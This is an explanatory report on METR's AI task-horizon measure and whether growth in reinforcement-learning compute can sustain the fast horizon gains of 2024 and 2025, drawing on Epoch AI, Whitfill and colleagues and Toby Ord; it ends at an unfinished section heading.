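# Can scaling reinforcement-learning compute keep AI task horizons growing?

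## Task horizons, reinforcement learning and inference compute

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the task. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports time horizons at a 50% success rate of three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

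Task horizons had been growing exponentially since 2019, and from about 2024 they grew faster. Developers had just begun to train their models with large amounts of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to whether each attempt succeeds. RL compute started from almost nothing, so it could rise very fast. In *How far can reasoning models scale?*, the research institute Epoch AI described tenfold growth every few months. It estimated that at that pace RL compute would match the total compute of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, and could then grow only about as fast as training compute as a whole, roughly fourfold a year. Researchers disagree about whether RL caused the faster horizon growth of 2024 and 2025 and, if it did, whether that growth can last once RL compute rises more slowly.

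### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) made the original measurement in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, for which they collected 170 tasks that take a person between one second and 30 hours. A three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to greatly speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past data.

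To measure how long tasks take people, METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do them in the same computing environment the models use. The professionals had about five years of experience on average and earned bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. For tasks with no successful time, METR's researchers estimated one.

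These lengths are rough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. Kwa and colleagues expect that leaving out failed attempts makes long tasks look shorter than they are. According to the later METR analysis, however, the longest tasks are likely to look too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

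Next, each model attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. METR estimates h and β separately for each model by choosing the pair that makes the observed successes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. When t equals h, the fraction is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which p is 80%, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

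A hypothetical model attempts three tasks twelve times each, and succeeds eight times at a one-hour task, six times at a two-hour task and four times at a four-hour task. The curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 exactly fits these success rates of two thirds, one half and one third. The model's 50% time horizon is two hours. Its 80% time horizon is a quarter of that, 30 minutes, which is calculated from the curve because the model never attempted a 30-minute task. A successor with the same slope and a 50% time horizon of four hours would have only fairly modest gains in success rates, from 50% to 67% on two-hour tasks and from 80% to 89% on half-hour tasks.

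For real models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% time horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.8 and 1. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements. A main author of the original paper, writing for METR (2026), points out that a model's 80% time horizon can therefore fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks, because the extra successes flatten the curve.

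A task horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do, though people often misread it as the time the system can work unsupervised. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. An AI system's chance of success also isn't 50% on every task at its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is also new to the work. On a handful of real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

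The suite covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, with horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter. The suite's tasks are also self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scored, and most jobs are none of these. Developers can use any task that a program can grade for RL, and they train heavily on such tasks, so METR thinks it is hard to build an automatically graded test that does not overstate how well models do on real work.

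### How fast horizons have grown

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's time horizon against its release date and found that time horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, re-measured 14 models and published doubling times for three overlapping periods. In the table, the growth per year is 2^(365/d), where d is the doubling time in days.

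| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Growth per year | Doubling time, 228 tasks (January 2026) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (about 7 months) | 3.6x | 196 days (about 7 months) | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6x | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10x | 89 days | 17x |

The gap between the top and bottom rows compounds quickly. Over two years, growth of 3.6x a year multiplies a horizon by 13, and growth of 17x a year multiplies it by about 300.

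The bottom row is clearly less reliable than the top one. METR gave a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the figure since 2023, equivalent to growth of 4.8x to 10.6x a year, but gave none for the figure since 2024. Kwa and colleagues had already reported low confidence in a separate 2024–2025 trend because it included only seven frontier models. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. The move to the larger suite cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the line between them.

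The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. In January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had timed human baselines, and METR acknowledges that a systematic error in the other estimates could misstate how much growth accelerated in 2025. But the known mistakes look too small to undo the acceleration. In March 2026 METR corrected a fitting error, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. About six and a half doublings separate the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from Claude Opus 4.5.

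A batch of tasks that happens to be easy for AI systems raises every model's score together, so it distorts the trend in horizons less than their level. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend line more than any single point on it. Individual estimates have historically had error bars of about a factor of two in each direction. These widened as models neared the limit of what the task suite could measure, and METR now calls values above 16 hours unreliable.

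### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and chains of thought

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. Until 2023, most progress came from increasing the scale of pretraining. OpenAI raised the amount of pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

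The developer then trains the model with reinforcement learning (RL). It sets the model a task whose result a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts it to make what it did in successful attempts more likely and what it did in failed ones less likely. One complete attempt, from first token to score, is an episode. The task, its tools and its scoring program together form an RL environment. RL compute is all the computation this process uses, including generating the attempts.

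An episode's score gives a model little information relative to the computation used to produce it. On the Oxford estimate, each token still offers the model about three bits of information late in pretraining. A pass-or-fail episode offers at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds about half the time, because a predictable result teaches it little. Hard maths problems take episodes of 10,000 tokens or more, and long software tasks perhaps a million. These bit counts are upper limits on what a model could learn, and don't measure how useful the information is. According to the same analysis, knowing whether an attempt worked may be far more useful than knowing the exact wording of a stray comment on the web.

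This training mainly teaches models to reason at length before they answer. They write a chain of thought, which is working text that they can build on as they go, and developers call models trained to do this reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 was the first. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI compared o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and credited o1's much better results in maths and science to the new kind of training, since OpenAI had not used much more training compute. Chains of thought have since grown longer. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the first version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000.

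A model runs its network once for every token it writes, so a longer chain of thought takes more inference compute, the computation needed each time someone uses the model. Inference scaling means using more of it on the same task, by letting the model reason for longer or by having it try many times and keeping the best result. METR's tests use a lot of inference compute. On the main part of its suite, METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. A time horizon therefore describes a model working within a given token budget.

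### Paying once and paying every time

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference on every task. Suppose training costs $500 million and inference costs 20 cents a task. Spread over 100 million tasks, training costs $5 a task, far more than inference. Spread over 10 billion tasks, it costs five cents. At that volume, doubling the training budget adds five cents to the cost of each task, while doubling the inference compute adds 20 cents.

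Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) observes that this arithmetic made AI resemble the software business, with a large upfront cost and a small cost for each extra customer. Gains that depend on more inference compute disrupt that pattern, because adding customers does not reduce the inference cost per customer. That recurring cost can fall, however. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, as developers learn to get the same result from smaller models and shorter reasoning chains.

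Scaling up RL compute adds to training costs, but at first it added very little. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, illustrates why in *How Well Does RL Scale?* If pretraining takes 100 units of compute, a tenfold increase in RL from 1 unit to 10 raises the total by 9%, from 101 to 110. Once RL has caught up with pretraining, a further tenfold increase, from 100 units to 1,000, multiplies the total by 5.5, from 200 to 1,100.

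Although RL training and inference are budgeted separately, part of the benefit of RL is that it lets a model make good use of a longer chain of thought. Users get that benefit only when they pay for the extra tokens.

### Reading charts with logarithmic axes

Charts of time horizons against release date usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent multiplication by equal amounts. The distance from 1 minute to 10 minutes, for example, is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. A rising straight line on such a chart means the time horizon has a constant doubling time, so growth that speeds up in absolute terms looks steady.

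Charts of performance against compute often use a logarithmic horizontal axis, which makes large increases in compute look small. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in performance requires multiplying compute by the same factor, such as ten. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) examines a much-admired chart of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. The best o3 result appears only a modest distance to the right of the o1 results, but that version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person.

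On such a chart, a line half as steep needs the square of the compute multiple for the same gain, and a line a third as steep needs the cube. The score is S = a + b × log₁₀(C), where C is compute and b is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase. A method that gains 30 points per tenfold increase needs 10x the compute to gain 30 points and 100x to gain 60, while one that gains 15 points per tenfold increase needs 100x and 10,000x. Ord's comparison of RL compute with inference compute has this form.

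Small errors in reading a slope therefore cause large errors in estimates of the compute needed. If the second line were two thirds as steep as the first instead of half, the 60-point climb would take 1,000x the compute, a tenth of the earlier figure. The slope also depends on which part of the curve is measured. Benchmark scores cannot go above 100%, so the full curve is an S that looks straight between about 20% and 80%, and a line drawn near the top looks flatter for that reason alone. If the whole curve shifts left, every score takes less compute by the same factor, but the slope stays the same, so each further gain still multiplies the compute needed by as much as before.

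On a chart of time horizon against compute with logarithmic axes, a straight line means that the horizon grows as a fixed power of compute. If that power were one half, a value chosen only for illustration, quadrupling RL compute would double the time horizon. RL compute that grew tenfold every four months would then multiply the horizon by about 32 in a year. If compute growth slowed to fourfold a year and the power stayed the same, the horizon would double once a year.

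## The view that growth will fall back to the pace of total compute

Some analysts think the fast growth in task horizons in 2024 and 2025 was a one-time gain. On this view, horizons grew faster only while RL compute was catching up with pretraining compute, and their growth should return to roughly its old pace once RL compute has caught up. Epoch AI set out the compute side of this argument in 2025. In early 2026, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong applied it to task horizons in *METR Time Horizons*.

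### How quickly RL compute catches up

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and reported that o3 had used ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI took this figure to cover only RL compute. On OpenAI's chart, an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute solved about a quarter of the AIME problems. A model with so little total compute, including pretraining, could hardly have done that.

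OpenAI could afford a jump of this size because its initial spending was small. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He called this a "crossover point", when a powerful new method is still early on its scaling curve, and said that companies were quickly raising their RL spending towards hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

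Suppose, hypothetically, that RL compute is 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months. After eight months, RL compute has grown a hundredfold and equals pretraining compute, while total training compute has only doubled. Another hundredfold increase in RL compute over the next eight months would require total training compute to grow about fiftyfold. At the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimated in 2025, total training compute would grow about 2.5x in that time.

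After parity, the growth of RL compute drops from three orders of magnitude a year to about 0.6, so a tenfold increase takes about 20 months instead of four. Developers can still shift more of the budget to RL, but RL already has half of it at parity, so the shift can add at most one more doubling.

The initial ratio of RL to pretraining compute mainly affects when RL catches up. Epoch AI estimated that RL compute for reasoning models of early 2025 ranged from less than 0.01% of pretraining compute to about 20%. At the hypothetical growth rate, RL would take 16 months to catch up from 0.01% and less than three from 20%. If pretraining compute also grows fourfold a year, RL starting at 1% would catch up in about ten months instead of eight.

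Slower growth in RL compute would slow task horizons only if their growth depends on it, and Epoch AI had only indirect evidence that it does. OpenAI's charts of AIME scores, and a similar chart for DeepSeek-R1, show scores rising by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in RL training. Epoch AI knew of no rigorous study of RL scaling, and said only that progress in reasoning models "may" slow. It also acknowledged that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress so far, in which case slower compute growth would matter less. But progress could also slow sooner if developers ran short of suitable problems, or had to spend so much on experiments that RL never reached the scale of the largest training runs.

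### A lasting lead at the old growth rate

The LessWrong contributor puts recent horizon growth at about 10x a year, a doubling every three and a half months, against 3.3x on METR's original seven-month trend. Two years at the fast rate give nearly seven doublings, or about 116x, compared with about 11x at the old rate. Horizons would then be about ten times longer than on the old trend, or two years ahead of it. If growth then returned to a seven-month doubling, they would stay two years ahead.

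The contributor's best guess in *METR Time Horizons* was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because RL compute probably couldn't keep growing at its current speed for much more than another year. In the scenario behind the tenfold figure, growth starts to slow in 2026 and is fully back on the old trend in 2027. The contributor says at least one of three things must be true: the speedup is temporary, AI systems will saturate the tests without becoming generally capable, or artificial general intelligence will arrive in the late 2020s.

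Estimates of the lead depend on when the fast period ends. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 LessWrong post, thought RL had almost caught up with pretraining, and so put the lead at less than a year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar view in August 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*. He calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. The 2025 figures fitted a single jump at o3 followed by growth near the historical rate. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

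The fast period seems to have lasted longer than either of them assumed. METR reports that horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after its original paper, doubling every three and a half months. The trend of doubling every seven months would have given a 2.4x rise. Part of the increase is the o3 jump itself, so the sixfold figure doesn't show how fast horizons grew after o3.

One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* saw a flat stretch after GPT-4 in METR's chart of 80% horizons, then a steep climb through o3, then a return to the earlier slope at a higher level, as the catch-up argument implies. Another replied that the 50% chart showed no such clear slowdown.

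### Deriving horizon growth from compute growth

The catch-up argument assumes that horizons will grow at the pace of total compute once RL's head start is gone. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give a reason to expect this growth rate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, although they do not argue for an RL catch-up. Their model does not distinguish RL from pretraining, and they treat 2019 to 2025 as one steady trend.

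They start from effective compute. A developer trains a model with an amount of compute C, and better algorithms make each unit of it go further. If A is the multiplier for algorithms, a doubling of A gives the same result from half the compute. The 50% time horizon h is then some function of the product:

h = F(A × C)

Whitfill and colleagues assume nothing about F except that it is smooth. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so growth of 100x a year is twice as fast as growth of 10x. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, which gives

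growth of h = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

The factor γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. If γ is one half, 1% more effective compute makes the horizon 0.5% longer.

Next they need to know what makes algorithms improve. They borrow a standard equation from the economics of ideas and assume that the only input is E, the compute that researchers spend on experiments:

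rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−θ) × E^λ

Here λ is the return on more experiments, and θ expresses how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^θ. When experiment compute grows at a steady rate, this fraction settles down. If algorithms improve too fast, the denominator outruns the numerator and progress slows; if they improve too slowly, progress picks up. The two balance when

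growth of A = (λ/θ) × growth of E

At the rates at which compute has been growing, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that the balance comes about within months, so they ignore the transition. The last step is to assume that developers divide their research and development (R&D) compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. C and E then both grow as fast as the total, and

growth of h = γ × (1 + λ/θ) × growth of total R&D compute

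By itself, this equation allows γ to change as compute rises. Whitfill and colleagues rule that out by arguing that if horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant too, and F must be a power law. Halving the growth rate of compute, for example from 4x a year to 2x, then doubles the horizon's doubling time.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when horizon and compute are both plotted on logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of openly released models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

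They then fitted a line through 30 data points. Each combination of model family and benchmark got its own starting height, but all shared one slope. The shared slope accounted for most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

The largest models fell somewhat below the line, and Whitfill and colleagues suspected this was because of how Meta had trained them. Meta trained its Llama models of 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on the same text, so the bigger models had less text for their size than is efficient. The researchers therefore used a standard pretraining formula to replace each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same prediction error. This raised R² to 0.949.

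The slope in the adjusted fit, γ, is about 0.454. Tenfold more training compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute. Neither Llama 3.1 nor Qwen 2.5 is a reasoning model, so this is the most direct estimate of how horizons scaled with training compute before reasoning models, but weak evidence about the effect of RL compute.

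Whitfill and colleagues also used the slope to estimate how fast algorithms had improved. They divided horizon growth by γ and subtracted the growth in training compute, which left algorithmic progress of about 3.5x a year. That agrees well with an earlier estimate for pretraining, but the 95% interval, converted from their logarithmic units, runs from roughly 2x to 37x a year. They say their test is consistent with the theory but not decisive, because it covers only two families and the line may bend.

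The time horizon could plausibly grow as a power of compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the measures that do. The paper also gives a simple account of benchmark accuracy, in which a model must get every token of an answer right. Its chance of success is e^(−L × T), where T is the number of tokens and L is the model's prediction error per token, which falls as a power of training compute. That chance is one half when T is about 0.69 / L, so the horizon in tokens also grows as a power of training compute.

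However, this picture overstates the compute needed to double the horizon. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving L takes about 90 times the compute, so on this picture doubling the horizon would also take about 90 times, whereas the Llama and Qwen slope implies 4.6 times. One likely reason is that agents working on METR's tasks can notice and repair mistakes, so a single bad token rarely ends the attempt.

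### What a compute slowdown would do to horizons

To turn the model into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues needed past and future compute for one company, and they chose OpenAI. They compiled figures for its R&D compute from 2018 to 2025, excluding inference, from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and found that compute and horizons had grown at nearly the same rate. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by the news site The Information. In these projections, growth continues at its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. After 2030, the researchers held growth at the 2029–2030 rate.

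On this path, the one-month 50% horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The one-month 80% horizon arrives seven years later than it would if the trend continued unchanged.

Slower growth delays distant milestones more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens at the slower rate. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, a horizon that the old trend would have reached a year later takes two years and arrives one year late. One that was four years away takes eight and arrives four years late. The 80% horizon always trails the 50% horizon, so models reach a given length later at 80% reliability, and the delay is longer.

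The delays lengthen if the returns to compute are falling. Whitfill and colleagues refitted the Llama and Qwen data with a curve that can bend, and it fitted slightly better (R² 0.972), with γ declining as compute rose. With this fit, the one-week 50% horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two. They present all these dates as illustrations of the mechanism, and the accuracy of the dates depends on OpenAI's projections.

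The model also gives a rough rate of horizon growth for any rate of compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/θ at OpenAI. With γ at 0.454, this implies that the logarithm of the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as the logarithm of R&D compute. The table applies that factor to several rates of compute growth.

| Growth of R&D compute per year | Growth of time horizon per year | Doubling time |
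|---|---|---|
| 5x | 4.2x | 5.8 months |
| 4x | 3.4x | 6.8 months |
| 2.5x | 2.3x | 10.3 months |
| 2x | 1.8x | 13.6 months |

The 4x row is very close to METR's long-run trend of seven months. This gives the model some support because the slope comes from Meta's and Alibaba's models, independently of METR's trend line. Whether horizons would settle at that pace depends on how fast total compute grows from now on, and estimates of that growth vary.

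Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum analysis, estimates about 3.55x a year for the raw computing power of the largest training systems. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year in late 2026 and OpenAI's 3x. Since a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year, the two companies' compute would be growing roughly 6x and 4.5x a year.

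There are several reasons to doubt that this can last. About a third of developers' scaling has come from training runs getting longer, by about 1.4x a year. Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. After that, growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x unless developers add chips faster. Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing uncertain returns will expand in steps, waiting to see the return on each, and that every tenfold increase lengthens the wait.

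The supply of chips sets a harder limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes how the leading companies have increased their compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Once they hold most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. At 2.5x, the model gives a doubling time of about ten months for task horizons, so horizon growth could fall below its rate before RL.

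### The assumption of steady past growth

Whitfill and colleagues wrote two months before METR's January 2026 update, and their derivation relies on horizons having grown at a constant rate since 2019. The newer data make a constant rate hard to defend. METR's updated estimates are that horizons have grown 6.9x a year since 2023 and, less reliably, about 17x a year since 2024. The table gives horizon growth of 4.2x a year when R&D compute grows 5x a year. R&D compute would have had to grow about 9x a year to produce 6.9x, and about 25x a year to produce 17x.

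Total compute did not accelerate like that, so something else must have sped up the growth of horizons. A catch-up in RL is an obvious candidate. If a unit of RL compute raised horizons far more than a unit of pretraining compute while RL was small, horizons could have accelerated even if total compute kept growing at the same rate. Epoch AI finds a similar acceleration in its broader index of benchmark scores. The index's frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

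This matters for the forecasts because they multiply future compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. If a one-time RL boost inflated horizon growth towards the end of the period, that ratio is too high, and the slowdown will be worse than Whitfill and colleagues calculated. But if RL permanently raised the return on compute, the ratio is too low and the forecast dates are too late. The data up to 2025 are consistent with either explanation.

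The LessWrong contributor takes the speedup as a sign that progress depends less on compute than analysts had believed, because companies can find new methods, such as RL, that use only a fraction of the training budget. This fits poorly with the compute-based model. In 2024 and 2025, AI companies got about two extra years of horizon growth "essentially for free", since their compute costs rose no faster than before. The contributor still expected a slowdown, but horizon growth could speed up again if companies find another such method.

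### AI systems as research labour

Whitfill and colleagues also assume that experiment compute alone limits progress in algorithms. This excludes what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. They acknowledge this and expect their model to hold only until such a process begins.

In an appendix they add human researchers to the equation, with labour contributing about two thirds of the research input and compute the rest. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6x a year. If that continues while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%, which hardly changes the forecast.

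The result changes if AI systems count as researchers. If compute grows only 2x a year but AI makes the effective research workforce grow tenfold a year (an illustrative figure), the same equation has horizons doubling about every eight months, compared with every 15 months if the workforce grows 1.6x a year. Enough AI labour would therefore make up for the whole compute slowdown, provided that extra researchers remain useful when experiments are scarce. The equation assumes they do, but economists of AI progress disagree on this point. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presents as a rough note, Tom Davidson was not convinced by the objection that progress needs compute-heavy experiments.

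METR gathered some direct evidence between August and October 2026, when it examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models, with access to internal data and staff. Whitfill was one of the assessment's four authors. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR judged that Anthropic was probably progressing on well-specified tasks at about twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though anything from 1.3x to 3x would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, mainly by helping human researchers, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

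The evidence comes from one company, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Adding other companies' models lowers the estimated speedup to 1.4x. That estimate would be more accurate if Anthropic had simply been behind its rivals in 2025. Even a 1.4x speedup is hard to reconcile with a model in which horizon growth speeds up only when compute growth does.

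## The view that reinforcement learning scales poorly and its gains are paid for in use

The catch-up argument concerns how fast RL compute can grow. In October 2025 Ord examined how much capability each increase brings and concluded that the returns are poor. He argued that companies could afford the early increases only because they started from almost nothing, and that most of the benefit comes from longer chains of thought, which cost money every time someone uses the model. If he is right, further growth in task horizons will depend mainly on using more inference compute per task.

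### The two o1 charts

Ord's estimate starts from two charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1. Both show the share of AIME problems that o1 solves in a single attempt, one against the compute OpenAI used for RL and the other against the inference compute o1 used on the test. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers.

Ord read each axis as covering almost exactly two orders of magnitude. Over that range, 100x more inference compute raises the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100x more RL compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%. Inference adds about 30 points per tenfold increase and RL about half that, so RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain, or 10,000x more compute to go from 20% to 80%. Similarly, 10x more RL compute raises the score about as much as 3x more inference compute (roughly the square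 root of 10).

The 10,000x figure is a round number. A straight line through Ord's readings gains 16.5 points per tenfold increase, so it takes about 4,300x to gain 60 points. An S-shaped logistic curve takes about 11,000x. Small misreadings affect the estimate at least as much as the choice of curve. If the true scores were 30% and 70%, the straight line would give only 1,000x.

Ord has more support for the inference slope than for the RL slope. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, climbed at almost the same rate on another AIME-style test, and so did several families of OpenAI models on ARC-AGI. He acknowledges that some models level off below 80% or climb more slowly. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared benchmark scores with the tokens models used and found that, in every release period, scores stopped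 rising past a certain number of tokens. That number has generally been higher for newer models.

Extra inference compute also raises scores less when it is used for repeated attempts. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of AIME problems with one attempt each, 83% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Using 64 times as much compute raised the score by nine points, far less than the same increase does on Ord's line, although scores this high leave less room to rise.

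### The o3 and GPT-5 comparisons

Ord then checked the RL slope against the chart from OpenAI's o3 launch, which uses a different version of AIME. The chart covers three orders of magnitude of training for o1 and one more for o3. The score rises 62 points over this 10,000x increase, from about 26% to 88%. This agrees well with his first estimate.

The agreement has two weaknesses. OpenAI's presenters did not explain the chart's horizontal axis, and Epoch AI describes it only as "most likely" RL compute. The last tenfold step also goes from o1 to o3, so it includes the effect of anything else OpenAI improved between the two models. If those improvements helped, RL alone contributed less than the chart suggests.

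Ord also checked his rule against the token counts of released models. o3 was trained with ten times as much RL compute as o1, so by his rule it should match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. OpenAI's chart of scores against tokens shows that it does. GPT-5 also needs about a third as many tokens as o3 to reach the same scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

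The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence. OpenAI has not published how much RL compute that model used, and Ord says only that the result would fit a further tenfold increase. He has no training curves for other companies. He reasons that their base models and reasoning models are roughly on par with OpenAI's, so none of them can be scaling RL notably better. But a company that gains more from each increase in RL compute could have used less of it and reached the same performance.

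### From 10,000x to 1,000,000x

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100x more pretraining compute than the one before. Ord wanted to know how much extra RL compute would give a similar boost, and he called his answer an educated guess. It combines two estimates:

- A 100x increase in training compute is worth about a 1,000x increase in inference compute.
- An increase in inference compute is worth the square of that increase in RL compute, which is the ratio he read from the o1 and o3 charts.

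Squaring 1,000 gives 1,000,000. He illustrated a millionfold increase with the data centre where xAI trained Grok 4, which held 200,000 chips. Every chip would have to be replaced with five data centres of the same size, and running them would take five years of the world's electricity.

Squaring also magnifies any error in the 1,000x estimate, which is near the top of the range in Ord's sources. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The models choose moves by searching ahead, so Jones could vary both training and search. Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15x increase in search at the same playing strength, so a hundredfold increase would replace about 225x.

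Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated that 100x to 1,000x more inference compute could replace about 100x of training compute, but they expected this only on tasks that involve sequential reasoning or that split into easier parts. When they extended the Hex experiment, the exchange rate changed with skill. Weak players needed about 40x more search to replace 10x of training, while players near perfect play needed about 13x more search to replace 40x of training.

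Both studies predate reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla repeated the comparison with data that include them, grouping models by training compute and counting the tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. One group needed 111,300 tokens, and a group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that 10x more training compute is worth about 25x (1.4 orders of magnitude) more inference, but the two token counts differ by only 14x.

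Ord's earlier essay for Forethought gave a wider range, estimating that 10x more inference compute is worth between 3x and 10x more pretraining compute. The table converts each estimate to a 100x increase in training compute and then squares it, as Ord does.

| Source | Inference compute worth 100x training compute | Implied RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | 225x | 50,000x |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 100x to 1,000x | 10,000x to 1,000,000x |
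| Ruiloba Portilla | 200x to 630x | 40,000x to 400,000x |
| Forethought | 100x to 10,000x | 10,000x to 100,000,000x |
| Ord's chain | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |

The measured exchange rates mostly imply tens or hundreds of thousands rather than a million. These products are all imprecise, because the rates come from small ranges of compute and from different tasks, and the squaring step comes from a mathematics exam.

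Even at the lowest figure, RL would be a slow way to gain a GPT-sized step. If compute grows fourfold a year, a 100x increase takes a little over three years, a 10,000x increase between six and seven, and a 1,000,000x increase ten.

### Why the early increases were almost free

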